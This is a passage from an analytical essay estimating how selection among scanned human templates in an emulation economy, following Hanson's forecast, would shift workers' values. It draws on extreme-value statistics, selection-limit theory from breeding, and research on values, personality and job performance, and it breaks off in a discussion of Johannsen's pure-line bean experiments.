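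$$M_n \approx \sqrt{2 \ln n} - \frac{\ln \ln n + \ln 4\pi - 2\gamma}{\sqrt{8 \ln n}} ,$$

where $\gamma$ is about 0.577. For 1,000 people this comes to 3.27.

A small gain in standard deviations could still be worth a lot of money. If lawyers average 100 contracts with a standard deviation of 20, the best of 1,000 people would complete 165 and the best of 10,000 would complete 177. That is a 7% edge, and a 2% edge was enough to ruin Ben. Lenders might therefore pay for thousands of extra scans if scanning became cheap. But at a correlation of −0.2, they would lower the workforce's expected leisure score by only another 0.12.

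The expected score is also a poor guide to any one winner. *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020) gives the variance of the winner's value score, which for standardised scores is

$$1 - \rho^2 + \rho^2\, \mathrm{Var}(\text{best}) ,$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(\text{best})$ is the variance of the best output. When the correlation is weak, nearly all of this comes from the first two terms, so a larger pool doesn't make the winner's values easier to predict. A stronger correlation does. With 1,000 people, a correlation of −0.5 instead of −0.2 would cut the chance that the winner likes leisure more than the average human from one in four to about 3%.

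### When chance can eliminate the best

These calculations assume that the best template always wins in the end. In nature, the animal with the best genes may die before it breeds. Barton and Sachdeva (2024), in *Limits to selection on standing variation in an asexual population*, worked out how far selection can go when such accidents happen and neither mutation nor recombination (the reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction) adds new variation. They knew of no earlier work on the problem, despite its simplicity.

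Their model starts with $N$ individuals, each of a different type. Each type has a log growth factor $z$, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and variance $V_0$. Each of the $N$ places in the next generation goes to an exact copy of a parent chosen at random, with probability proportional to $e^z$. A type that leaves no copies never returns. Eventually, the descendants of one individual fill the population, and the total gain is that individual's $z$.

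The outcome depends on whether selection or chance acts faster. A type one standard deviation above average needs about $1/\sqrt{V_0}$ generations to pull clearly ahead, which is 100 generations if the standard deviation of growth is 1%. Chance alone would remove most of the variety in about $N$ generations. The ratio of these times is $N\sqrt{V_0}$, the population size times the standard deviation of growth. Barton and Sachdeva found that in large populations this number alone determines the result, measured in standard deviations.

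**Weak selection.** If $N\sqrt{V_0}$ is far below 1, chance decides the winner before selection can do much. The variance shrinks by a fraction $1/N$ per generation. In each generation, the average log growth factor rises by the variance that remains, so the expected total gain is

$$V_0 \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^{t} = N V_0 .$$

The total gain in log growth is therefore the population size times the initial variance, $NV_0$, or $N\sqrt{V_0}$ initial standard deviations. With ten individuals and a 1% standard deviation, the expected gain is a tenth of a standard deviation. Individual results vary about as widely as the original types did, so the winner is often worse than average.

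When selection is strong ($N\sqrt{V_0}$ far above 1), the winner comes from the top of the distribution, though it is rarely the very best type. A new line with a growth advantage of $z$ has only about a $2z$ chance of surviving its first generations. For example, if 40,000 individuals have growth factors with a standard deviation of 0.25%, about 54 of them will be more than three standard deviations above average. Each of those lines has less than a 2% chance of surviving, so on average about one does.

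The same reasoning gives the general formula. The expected number of surviving lines that start more than $Z$ standard deviations above average is $2N\sqrt{V_0}\,\varphi(Z)$, where $\varphi$ is the height of the bell curve. When this number is $\ln 2$, there are even odds that no line better than $Z$ survives. Solving for $Z$ gives the approximate expected gain:

$$\sqrt{2 \ln \left(1.15\, N\sqrt{V_0}\right)} .$$

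Barton and Sachdeva checked this by simulating 1,000 populations of 40,000 at each of three strengths of selection. They repeated the simulations with a Laplace distribution, which has fatter tails than a bell curve and so produces more extreme individuals. The last row of this table gives the expected best of 40,000, which would be the result if accidents never eliminated a type.

| $N\sqrt{V_0}$ | Standard deviation of growth per generation | Average winner, bell curve | Average winner, Laplace |
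|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.025% | 2.14 | 2.84 |
| 100 | 0.25% | 3.08 | 4.84 |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 3.73 | 6.55 |
| No accidental losses | Any | 4.19 | 7.41 |

The population also takes a long time to become uniform. Under strong selection, the variance stays about the same for the first $1/\sqrt{V_0}$ generations, while the average rises by about one standard deviation. Much later, the expected variance, which is an average over many possible populations, falls in proportion to $1/t^3$, so doubling the time cuts it to an eighth. The variance in a typical single population falls faster, at an exponential rate, but the two best surviving types are almost tied in a few populations, and these slow the decline of the average. If one type grows 0.01% faster than the other, its share relative to the other takes about 10,000 generations to increase by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7.

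Two clans of emulations with nearly equal output could share the work for a long time. If they held different values, the workforce's average values would stay between theirs, and where the average finally settled would depend on a difference in output too small for most employers to notice.

### Robertson's limit

Animal breeders have had a theory of selection limits since Robertson's *A theory of limits in artificial selection* (1960). Robertson asked how far a herd could improve before it ran out of useful genetic differences. Selection makes good genes more common, but a small herd can lose a good gene when the few animals carrying it by chance do not pass it on. Robertson showed that the expected limit for a given herd depends only on $N i$, the effective number of parents times the selection intensity. When $N i$ is small and genes act separately, the total gain is $2N$ times the gain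 in the first generation, and half of it comes within about $1.4N$ generations.

With 20 parents per generation, for example, the limit would be 40 times the first generation's gain, and the herd would be halfway there after about 28 generations. Barton and Sachdeva's result for weak selection has the same form, but with $N$ in place of $2N$ because their individuals carry one copy of each gene, while cattle carry two.

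Under strong selection, the formula no longer works for clones. At $N\sqrt{V_0} = 100$, it predicts a gain of 100 standard deviations, but the simulated winner averaged 3.08. Unlike clones, a sexual population can far surpass its best founder, because its descendants can combine good genes from different animals.

Robertson also found that quick progress conflicts with reaching the furthest limit. Suppose a breeder measures 100 animals in each generation. Keeping the best ten gives an intensity of 1.75 and an $N i$ of 17.5, while keeping the best 50 gives an intensity of 0.80 and an $N i$ of 40. The herd improves faster at first if the breeder keeps ten, but it stops improving sooner because more good genes have been lost by chance. To reach the furthest limit, the breeder should keep half of the animals.

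### What stored templates change

An emulated clan can have accidents too. Its first few copies might join a firm that goes bankrupt, or start work just before a recession, and their lender might shut them down. But the template is still on file, and anyone with access to it can restart the clan, so an accident only delays the best template. If lenders keep testing the stored templates, the limit is the plain $M_n$, however small the differences in growth are. In the simulated populations with a growth standard deviation of 0.025%, this would raise the average winner from 2.14 standard deviations to 4.19.

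Storage also removes the breeder's trade-off between how fast the average moves and how far it can eventually go. A lender can copy only the top template today and still go back to the other 999 if the work changes, as long as the store keeps one intact file for each person. Robertson discussed poultry breeders who wanted to keep strains for later use and had to maintain living flocks to do it. An unselected strain needed an especially large flock because its most useful genes were likely to be rare and easy to lose.

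A stored template is useful only if somebody runs it, and lenders who gave up on one after a bad year might never learn that it was the best, particularly if a rival clan had since built a reputation and centuries of experience. Owners could also withdraw or delete templates. Losing the best of 1,000 would make little difference, though, because the second best has an expected output 2.95 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.24 for the best.

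Storage cannot recover anyone the laboratory never scanned. James (1971), in *The founder effect and response to artificial selection*, studied the equivalent problem for herds and flocks started from a few animals. If selection is strong enough to preserve any good gene that is present, the outcome depends on whether the founders carried it. If a fraction $p$ of humanity has a trait, the chance that a pool of $n$ templates includes at least one person with it is $1 - (1 - p)^n$. For a trait found in one person in a thousand, the chance is 3.5% with 36 templates, 9.5% with 100 and 63% with 1,000. The values of a workforce descended from a few dozen people could therefore depend heavily on which people happened to be scanned.

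James also reports a fruit-fly experiment that shows how much further selection can go with two flies than with two templates. The experimenters selected for bristle number for 30 generations. With 40 parents per generation, lines founded by a single pair gained 7.2 bristles on average, the same as lines founded by five pairs. With only ten parents per generation, the single-pair lines gained 2.6 and the five-pair lines 4.6. Reshuffling the genes of two flies was enough to support a long response. With two templates, lenders can only choose the better one, whose expected output is 0.56 standard deviations above average.

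### Choosing 1,000 people from eight billion

Most of the people in Hanson's pool of up to a thousand would be exceptionally productive, so the pool would not be random. Selection would happen in two stages, first when scouts chose whom to scan and then when the templates competed.

Suppose that scouts could measure everyone's true output and chose the best 1,000 of 8 billion people, or one in 8 million. The cutoff would be 5.16 standard deviations above the human average. Robertson gives the selection intensity as the height of the bell curve at the cutoff divided by the fraction kept, which is 5.34 here, so the 1,000 would average 5.34 standard deviations above humanity. The best of them would also be the best of all 8 billion people, with an expected output 6.41 standard deviations above average. Sorting among the 1,000 would therefore raise the average by only another 1.07 standard deviations.

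Real scouts would have to rely on school records, earnings, interviews and reputations. If their ratings correlate 0.5 with true output, the chosen group's average output is half as high, $0.5 \times 5.34 = 2.67$. But the group's output varies much more, because its members all have nearly the same extreme rating and still differ in ways the scouts could not see. The remaining standard deviation is about $\sqrt{1 - 0.5^2} = 0.87$. Sorting then adds $3.24 \times 0.87 = 2.82$, for a total of 5.49.

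The same calculation for other levels of accuracy gives:

| Correlation of ratings with true output | Gain from scouting | Gain from sorting | Total | Expected leisure score if $\rho = -0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 | −0.65 |
| 0.3 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 4.7 | −0.94 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 5.5 | −1.10 |
| 0.8 | 4.3 | 2.0 | 6.3 | −1.25 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 1.1 | 6.4 | −1.28 |

Even mediocre scouting adds a lot to the shift, because choosing one person in 8 million is extremely selective. With better scouting, more of the shift also happens before anyone is copied. With perfect ratings, five-sixths of the change in leisure scores would already be present in the scanned group, so regulators who watched only the competition between clans would miss most of it.

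The number of candidates has a fairly small effect on the total. If only one person in a thousand agreed to a scan that destroys the brain, the scouts would choose 1,000 people from 8 million. With ratings that correlate 0.5 with output, the total would drop from 5.5 to 4.8.

The leisure scores in the table assume that ratings relate to values only through output. Scouts might instead rate people partly on how many hours they work. If ratings correlated at −0.4 with love of leisure, the chosen 1,000 would have an average leisure score of $-0.4 \times 5.34$, or about −2.1. That is four times the shift of −0.53 that scouting for output would cause at the same accuracy, and larger than any shift in the table. How people enter the pool could therefore affect values more than anything that happens afterwards.

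### If output does not follow a bell curve

All of these figures depend on the far tail of the bell curve, where there is almost no data to check it against. *The power of selection* (tsvibt, 2022) gives the usual argument for a bell curve, which is that the sum of many small random influences is roughly normal. Output may well have many small causes, but they could multiply instead of adding. For example, a talented lawyer might gain more from each extra hour of work than an ordinary lawyer would.

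With a Laplace distribution of the same variance, the best of 1,000 people would be 4.8 standard deviations above average instead of 3.24, and the best of 8 billion would be 16 instead of 6.4. A figure such as 5.34 is therefore an extrapolation, and the estimates for 1,000 random people are more reliable than those for the whole world.

The shift in values is less sensitive to this assumption, because sorting depends on who ranks first, not by how much. If ability follows a bell curve and each standard deviation of ability doubles a lawyer's output, the best of 1,000 lawyers would produce more than nine times as much as a typical one. But the same person would win, with the same leisure score, if each standard deviation added 20 contracts instead. If the correlation is between values and ability, the formula $\rho M_n$ still holds, with $M_n$ taken from the bell curve.

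A bend in the relation between values and ability would matter more. Among ordinary workers, those who dislike leisure may produce more because they work longer hours. Among the very best, everyone may already work as long as is useful, so the correlation could disappear and $\rho M_n$ would overstate the shift. A survey of a few hundred employees could easily miss such a bend, because it would usually include nobody more than three standard deviations above average.

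### Several jobs, several winners

A single clan takes over only if the same template is best at everything. If lawyers, surgeons and game designers need different abilities, each trade has its own winner, even if the jobs aren't very different. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* calculates how often the person who ranks first on one measure also ranks first on another. Among 20 people, with a correlation of 0.25 between the measures, the same person ranks first on both 11% of the time. Among 100 people, the correlation has to be about 0.91 for the chance to reach 50%.

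Having more winners makes the average value score more predictable without making the expected shift smaller. *Conditional Limits of W_p scale Mixture Distributions* (2008) gives a related result for the top few people on a single ranking. In a large enough pool, their value scores scatter independently around a common centre, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1 - \rho^2}$, or 0.98 for a correlation of −0.2. The scores of winners in different trades should scatter similarly if the winners are different people. If ten trades of equal size each had their own winner from a pool of 1,000, the workforce's expected leisure score would still be −0.65. But its standard deviation would be about 0.31, and the chance of it being above the human average would fall from one in four to about one in fifty.

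Different trades may also select for different values. Suppose that love of leisure correlates at −0.3 with output in law and at +0.1 with output in game design. The winning lawyer then has an expected score of −0.97, and the winning designer +0.32. If the two trades employ equal numbers, the workforce averages −0.32, half of what it would average if the correlation were −0.2 in both.

Specialisation also preserves disagreement. With ten winners and a correlation of −0.2, the workforce's values would vary almost as much as those of ten people picked at random. Competition could not remove this variation, because a surgeon's clan does not compete with a lawyer's for work. The average could still move if demand changed. If demand for surgeons doubled and demand for lawyers halved, the surgeon's values would become more common even if neither clan got better at its job.

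A few dozen templates cannot provide a separate winner for each of several hundred occupations, and in a pool that small, the same few versatile people could come first in many of them. Training a copy for a new trade also costs money, so an experienced clan may keep related jobs that a rarely used template could eventually do better.

### Hanson's forecast about values

In 1994, Hanson predicted that as wages fell, selection would favour capable people who were willing to work for little and who valued life even when it was hard. Soon, he wrote, the dominant values would be those of "the few initial uploads with the most extreme values". After that, values could change only as fast as people's values drift with age or adjust to extreme circumstances. He expected investors to speed this up by looking for capable people with extreme and pliable values, since they would be the most likely to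 repay their loans.

The prediction of extreme values depends on how much of the difference in output comes from values. Give each person a frugality score for how willing they are to work for little, and suppose that output depends on frugality and on skills unrelated to it. If frugality accounts for a share $w$ of the variance in output, its correlation with output is $\sqrt{w}$, and the winner's expected frugality score is $\sqrt{w}\, M_n$. With 1,000 random templates, this gives:

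| Share of output variance due to frugality | Winner's expected frugality score | People in the pool with a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.65 | About 260 |
| 25% | 1.62 | About 50 |
| 50% | 2.29 | About 11 |
| 100% | 3.24 | Almost none |

Hanson's forecast is literally correct only in the bottom row. At 25%, which is already a strong effect for one value, the winner would be more frugal than about 95% of people but much less frugal than the pool's most extreme members. Hanson noted that what matters is the wage per product, not per hour. A copy who costs $120 a day and drafts 13 contracts is cheaper per contract than one who costs $100 and drafts ten, so a more skilled copy can live more comfortably and still compete.

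Other parts of his essay also give reasons to doubt that the most extreme values would win. He expected selection to favour whatever brought a clan the highest long-term return on its investments, including its investments in leisure. A copy who never rested might earn less than one who rested enough to work well. People who eagerly copied themselves just because they liked having copies around would become more numerous for a while, then lose out as their copies failed to earn enough to cover their costs. In these cases, the winning attitude lies within the human range.

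His forecast is stronger for attitudes to death. Some profitable jobs would need copies that will probably be shut down afterwards. Many people would refuse, but others might think of being shut down as no worse than forgetting a party because they were too drunk. If a large share of the work were like this, refusing could cost a clan more than any ordinary advantage in skill could make up. The work would go to the best of those who accepted. If one person in a hundred had this attitude, a random pool of 1,000 would contain about ten, and the expected output of the best of them would be 1.54 standard deviations above the average, compared with 3.24 for the best of the whole pool.

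How soon this would happen depends on the lenders. If they let clans' growth factors vary with a standard deviation of 1%, average output would take about 100 rounds to rise by one standard deviation, and several hundred to get close to the best of 1,000 templates. If they tested every template thoroughly and copied only the best one, one round would be enough. Hanson thought that growth would be limited mainly by loans, hardware and how quickly the economy could absorb new workers.

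The second half of his forecast follows from the Price equation. Once each trade has a single clan, workers within a trade no longer differ because of their templates, so sorting can no longer move the average. New scans or a change in the work could restart it. If the legal trade came to reward different skills, a lender could open the stored file of someone who had ranked fortieth, and the legal workforce's values would change to that person's.

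Such changes would not add up to a trend. As long as output had a correlation of −0.2 with love of leisure, each new winner from the same 1,000 people would have an expected leisure score of −0.65, whether the work had changed once or fifty times. A closed pool would need new variation to move steadily further in one direction. The changes Hanson had in mind, from ageing and adjusting to hard conditions, would have to come from the copies' own lives.

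## How closely do people's values track their output at work?

Employees' values are only weakly related to how well they do their jobs. When researchers compare answers on a values questionnaire with supervisors' ratings, most of the correlations are below 0.1. Personality traits such as conscientiousness, which psychologists have studied much more, correlate with job performance at about 0.2, the strength assumed in most of the earlier examples.

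### How psychologists measure values

Most research on values uses a model by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defines values as goals that guide a person's choices across many situations. He arranges them in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as pleasure and excitement, are easy to pursue together, while opposite ones, such as excitement and security, usually conflict. Researchers can divide the circle into four broad values, ten basic ones or 19 narrow ones.

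Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) tested the latest version of Schwartz's values questionnaire on 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. Each of its 57 items describes someone by what matters to them, such as being wealthy, and respondents rate on a six-point scale how similar that person is to themselves. Schwartz's original survey, which asked people to rate abstract values as guiding principles in their lives, worked less well with adolescents and people with little education.

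Several items measure each value, and the score is more trustworthy if a person's answers to them agree. Psychologists express this agreement as internal reliability, where 1 is perfect. Schwartz and Cieciuch found average reliabilities of 0.84 for the four broad values, 0.76 for the ten basic ones and 0.70 for the 19 narrow ones. In the original survey, the figure for the basic values was only 0.61. Humility had the lowest reliability, at 0.47, so a single person's humility score means very little.

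Internal reliability can be high even if the scores don't last, because a bad mood could affect all of someone's answers on the same day. Testing people twice measures repeatability better. *Are We All the Same?* (Chheda, 2026) reports retest correlations of 0.64 to 0.88, with an average of 0.79, for the ten values in the Motives, Values, Preferences Inventory, a 200-item questionnaire for working adults. At 0.79, about a fifth of the variance in scores is noise, and a typical score is off by nearly half a standard deviation. A laboratory could question ten copies of the same template in different moods and average their answers, which would raise repeatability to 0.97. But if the scanned person had misunderstood a question, all ten copies would misunderstand it in the same way.

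Some people call nearly everything important, so researchers often subtract a person's average answer from each of their scores. The adjusted scores show the person's priorities and add up to zero. If sorting raised a workforce's score for achievement, its other scores would have to fall by the same total. The values opposite achievement on the circle, such as concern for other people's welfare, would probably fall most.

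Comparing people from different cultures is harder. Schwartz and Cieciuch found that the questions measure much the same values almost everywhere, but they could not show that equal scores mean equal commitment in different groups. A value score in standard deviations of the human population is therefore an idealisation. In practice, a laboratory would have to compare each template with people from a similar background.

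### Values and job performance

Chheda provides unusually direct evidence on values and performance. In the larger study, 4,710 employees of 34 American companies filled in the values questionnaire, and their supervisors rated them on getting results, teamwork, communication, hard work and following rules. In the smaller study, 426 full-time workers recruited online answered the values questions, then rated their own performance four or five months later. The table shows the correlations between values and performance in both studies.

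| Value | What it covers | Supervisors' ratings | Self-ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Success, status and control | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Affiliation | Company of other people | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Altruism | Helping others | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| Recognition | Attention and praise | −0.03 | 0.15 |
| Commerce | Money and business | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| Aesthetics | Art and literature | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Science | Knowledge and data | −0.06 | 0.11 |
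| Tradition | Customs and old-fashioned virtues | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Hedonism | Fun and pleasure | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Security | Certainty and order | −0.01 | −0.04 |

The self-ratings probably overstate the link between values and performance. The same person answered both questionnaires, and someone who wants success and status may also like to think of themselves as a good worker. Supervisors' ratings are the closer comparison, because lenders would measure output for themselves. All ten values together explained only about 1% of the variance in supervisors' ratings, so even the best weighted combination of values had a correlation of about 0.1 with rated performance.

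In the larger study, Chheda reports that 95% of the variance in performance ratings lay between companies, but doesn't explain why companies would differ so much. If the figure is right, the correlations mostly reflect differences between companies and could hide a stronger relation between values and performance among colleagues.

Other research on values and performance is limited. Adkins and Naumann, in *The Value of Achievement and Responses to the Work Environment*, studied 524 sales and service agents at a transport company and found that those who valued achievement performed better. Ismail, Karkoulian and Kertechian (2018), in *Which personal values matter most?*, had 270 participants in several types of job and described their study as one of the first in the field. The values associated with good performance differed between jobs, but with so few people in each job, some of those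 differences may be due to chance.

### Personality as a stand-in

The evidence on values is thin, so it helps to look at personality traits, which describe how someone usually behaves rather than what they think is important. One might expect conscientious people, who are organised, hard-working and dependable, to value achievement, and agreeable people, who are kind and cooperative, to value helping others. *Personality traits and personal values*, a meta-analysis of 60 studies, found relations of this kind, but they were generally not large.

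A trait's correlation with output can overstate how much sorting by output would shift a related value. Suppose love of order correlates at 0.4 with conscientiousness, which correlates at 0.2 with output. If love of order affects output only through conscientiousness, its own correlation with output is $0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.08$.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, combined earlier meta-analyses of the tests employers use to choose staff. The largest set of results for conscientiousness covered 48,100 people. The table gives their averages for the five main personality traits, first for general questionnaires and then for those that ask only about behaviour at work.

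| Trait | General, raw | General, corrected | Work-specific, raw | Work-specific, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Agreeableness | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Extraversion | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Emotional stability | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Openness to experience | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

Other reviews find effects of the same order of magnitude. *Big five personality traits and performance* (2021) pooled 54 meta-analyses with 554,778 participants and found a correlation of 0.20 between conscientiousness and job performance. Pletzer and Abrahams (2025), in *Personality and job performance*, also rank conscientiousness as the strongest predictor among the traits. They conclude that personality best explains misconduct at work, followed by voluntary helpfulness and then performance of a job's core tasks. A lender paying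 for finished contracts would care most about the core tasks.

Agreeableness has a small positive correlation with performance, so selection on ordinary job performance would make a workforce slightly kinder on average. But the correlation varies between workplaces. Given the spread that Sackett and colleagues report, it would be below −0.08 in about one workplace in ten.

Their estimate for integrity tests, which cover honesty and attitudes to breaking rules, is higher, at 0.31. These tests come closer to measuring a moral value than most personality questionnaires. But the estimate is an average of two meta-analyses, each with a little over 7,000 workers, that produced very different corrected estimates, 0.44 and 0.18.

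### Why the corrected figures differ

Two supervisors often disagree about the same worker, which weakens any correlation with their ratings. Sackett and colleagues mostly assume that supervisors' ratings have a reliability of 0.60. To estimate the correlation with error-free ratings, they divide the raw correlation by the square root of the reliability. For example, one of the meta-analyses they used had a raw correlation of 0.17 for conscientiousness, which becomes $0.17/\sqrt{0.60} = 0.22$.

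The shift formula needs a correlation of this corrected kind, because lenders who test many copies would know each template's output almost exactly. It also needs the person's true value score, and questionnaires measure that with error too. If the retest figure of 0.79 applies, the largest correlation with supervisors' ratings in Chheda's data, −0.06 for science, becomes

$$\frac{-0.06}{\sqrt{0.60} \times \sqrt{0.79}} = -0.09 .$$

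Researchers agree less about correcting for restricted range than about correcting for unreliable ratings. Suppose a company hires only people with high conscientiousness scores. Its employees will have similar scores, so the correlation between conscientiousness and performance will be weaker among them than among the applicants. Meta-analysts used to make large upward corrections for this. A standard 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter gave correlations with performance of 0.31 for conscientiousness and 0.51 for cognitive ability tests.

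Sackett and colleagues argue that many of these corrections were much too large. Most studies tested existing employees, whose employers had chosen them for other reasons. If a company hires the better half of its applicants on a test, the standard deviation of scores among those hired is 60% of that among all applicants. But if it hires on something else that correlates 0.5 with the test, the figure stays at 90% or more, unless the company takes fewer than a tenth of applicants. Sackett and colleagues therefore made no correction for most studies of existing employees, and their estimate for cognitive ability fell to 0.31.

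*Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023), published in the same journal, disputed the reasoning. The dispute matters a lot for employers who use ability tests but very little for this question, because Sackett and colleagues' figure for conscientiousness rose only from 0.19 to 0.22 when they assumed less reliable ratings and added an allowance for restricted range.

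Unpublished results could matter more. In *The Validity of Conscientiousness Is Overestimated in the Prediction of Job Performance*, Kepes and McDaniel (2015) reanalysed the largest collection of studies on conscientiousness and concluded that many small correlations had gone unpublished, which inflated the estimate by about 0.06. If the newer estimate of 0.19 has the same bias, the true figure is about 0.13.

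### Performance in different jobs

*Occupational characteristics moderate personality–performance relations in major occupational groups* (2021) compares nine groups of occupations, using 539 studies of 89,639 workers. According to Walton College's summary, *How Personality and Occupation Interact*, conscientiousness helps in most occupations, while the usefulness of other traits depends on the job. In professional jobs, openness to experience, which includes curiosity and a liking for new ideas, has a correlation of 0.20 with performance, compared with 0.14 for conscientiousness, according to figures quoted in *Criterion validity of the 10 personality aspects for performance in South Africa*. If emulated workers were mostly professionals, sorting might therefore raise their curiosity more than their diligence.

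Even one part of a trait can have opposite effects in different jobs. *Testing Relations of Crystallized and Fluid Intelligence and the Incremental Predictive Validity* describes an earlier meta-analysis in which orderly managers performed worse than other managers, while orderly skilled and semi-skilled workers performed better than their colleagues.

Job ratings may also leave out the cost of a worker's leisure, which matters much more for emulations than for human employees. A human lawyer pays for her own evenings, but a copy needs a computer whenever she is awake, so her leisure adds to the cost of her work. Hedonism has almost no correlation with supervisors' ratings, but supervisors don't adjust those ratings for the cost of keeping a worker alive. Hedonism also isn't quite the same as love of leisure, since someone can enjoy parties and still work long hours.

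Suppose lawyers' output per working hour has a standard deviation of 20%, and the share of their running time they are willing to spend working has a standard deviation of 10%, unrelated to skill. Working time then correlates at about $10/\sqrt{20^2 + 10^2} = 0.45$ with output per running cost. If love of leisure has a correlation of −0.5 with working time, its correlation with output per running cost is about −0.22. So −0.2 is plausible for love of leisure, even though the ratings of human employees suggest something near zero. For values that don't affect working time or living costs, 0.1 or less is a better guess.

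### Do the same correlations hold among the best?

The most productive person in a pool of 1,000 has an expected output 3.24 standard deviations above average. Only about three people in a group the size of Chheda's (4,710) would be that productive, and supervisors could not reliably identify them. If supervisors' ratings have a reliability of 0.60, a worker rated 3.24 standard deviations above average has an expected true output only 2.5 standard deviations above average. The correlations in this literature come almost entirely from ordinary workers.

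Studying only excellent workers would create a different problem. They all have similar output, which weakens the correlation even if the underlying relation is exactly the same. Suppose that love of leisure has a correlation of −0.2 with output in the whole population, and a researcher studies the most productive tenth. Their output has 41% of the original standard deviation. The range-restriction formula that Sackett and colleagues use then gives

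$$\frac{-0.2 \times 0.41}{\sqrt{1 + 0.2^2\,(0.41^2 - 1)}} \approx -0.08 .$$

A study of 100 top lawyers could easily miss a correlation of −0.08. Researchers might then conclude that love of leisure makes no difference among the best, even though each additional standard deviation of output would still go with a leisure score 0.2 lower, as it does for everyone else. It would be better to fit a curve across workers of all abilities and check whether its slope changes near the top.

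The shape of that curve could matter more than the disputed corrections. Two different curves can produce the same correlation of −0.2 in the whole population. In one, leisure scores fall steadily as output rises to one standard deviation above average, then level off. In the other, they stay flat up to that point and fall only beyond it, perhaps because only exceptional work requires giving up most other interests.

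| Relation between output and love of leisure | Expected leisure score of the best of 100 |
|---|---|
| Straight line | −0.50 |
| Leisure scores fall only below +1 | −0.26 |
| Leisure scores fall only above +1 | −1.80 |

The lower correlation for conscientiousness in professional jobs is weak evidence for the first curve. It may mean that diligence matters less in demanding work, but it comes from comparing different jobs, not better and worse workers in the same job. The second curve seems possible for a few consuming ambitions.

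Employee studies also leave out people without jobs. A laboratory that scanned people at random would include some who dislike work too much to look for it, and leaving them out of the studies could make the measured relation between leisure and output too weak. Those people would rarely win the competition, but the winner's score is measured against a population that includes them.

### The estimated shift

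If values relate linearly to output, the expected shift in values is the correlation times $M_n$, the expected output of the best person in the pool. The table below uses correlations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and assumes that the best template eventually does all the work. The percentile shows where the new average would stand among humans today.

| Correlation with output | People in the pool | Expected shift | Percentile of the new average | Standard deviation of the winner's score | Chance that the winner is on the other side of today's average |
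|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.25 | 60th | 1.00 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.32 | 63rd | 1.00 | 37% |
| 0.2 | 100 | 0.50 | 69th | 0.98 | 31% |
| 0.2 | 1,000 | 0.65 | 74th | 0.98 | 25% |
| 0.3 | 100 | 0.75 | 77th | 0.96 | 22% |
| 0.3 | 1,000 | 0.97 | 83rd | 0.96 | 16% |

For a value that goes with lower output, the percentiles are reversed. With a correlation of −0.2 and 100 templates, the average worker would love leisure as much as someone at the 31st percentile does today, which is an ordinary level. If scouts had already chosen the pool for productivity, values would shift further, but still in proportion to the correlation.

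If supervisors' ratings are a good guide to output, selection would shift the ten values in Chheda's questionnaire less than the middle rows suggest. The combination of values that best predicts the ratings correlates with them at about 0.1, or 0.13 after correcting for the ratings' unreliability. Selecting from 100 templates would shift even that combination by only about 0.33 standard deviations, and any single value by less.

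The predictable shift is smaller than the uncertainty in every row except the last, where the two are about equal. With a correlation of 0.2 and 100 templates, the winner's score has an 80% chance of falling between the 22nd and 96th percentiles. If two laboratories each scanned 100 random people and ran separate economies, the average values of their workforces would typically differ by 1.1 standard deviations, more than twice the shift that selection is expected to cause in either. Which person wins therefore affects the workforce's values more than the general tendency of selection does, at least while one clan does all the work.

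A workforce copied from one person would probably be unusual in some way, even if selection had no effect on values. If ten values were independent of one another, a random person would have a 65% chance of being in the top or bottom 5% of humanity on at least one of them. Real values overlap, so the chance is somewhat lower. For example, a clan copied from the best lawyer might be exceptionally devoted to tradition just because that lawyer happened to be.

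A questionnaire is a better guide to the winner's values than their output is. If values and output have a correlation of 0.2, knowing that someone is the most productive of 100 people reduces the standard deviation of their likely value score only from 1.00 to 0.98. A values questionnaire with a repeatability of 0.79 reduces it to 0.46. The questionnaire in Chheda's study takes about 15 to 20 minutes.

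## What happened when biologists selected among clones and within them?

The forecasts assume that competition can change how common each template is but cannot change the templates themselves. Biologists have tested a similar assumption on beans, single-celled animals, water fleas and a lakeside buttercup. When they selected among clones, the mix of clones changed within a few generations, and the average of the selected trait often changed too. When they selected within a single clone, the average usually did not change. In the exceptions, new heritable differences appeared during selection.

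### Johannsen's beans

Around 1900, biologists disagreed about what selection could do. The statistician Karl Pearson and the zoologist W. F. R. Weldon studied traits such as height, which follow a smooth bell curve across a population. They expected steady selection to keep shifting the curve in small steps. The Dutch botanist Hugo de Vries thought that new types arose suddenly, by mutation, and that selection could only determine which of them survived.

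The Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen tested these ideas on beans and published the results in *Ueber Erblichkeit in Populationen und in reinen Linien* (Johannsen, 1903). Bean plants fertilise themselves, so after many generations a plant's offspring are almost as genetically alike as the members of a clone. Johannsen called the descendants of one such plant a pure line.

*William Johannsen and the Genotype Concept* (Churchill, 1974) describes Johannsen's experiment. He collected 5,000 beans in the autumn of 1900 and weighed them. In spring he sowed the 25 smallest, the 25 largest and 100 of average weight. The large beans had larger offspring than the small ones, but the offspring were closer to the average than their parents were. This was expected, because Francis Galton had found the same regression in human height. Johannsen then regrouped the parent beans by the average weight of their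 offspring instead of their own weight. The curve now had two peaks instead of one. Beans of almost the same weight could have very different offspring.

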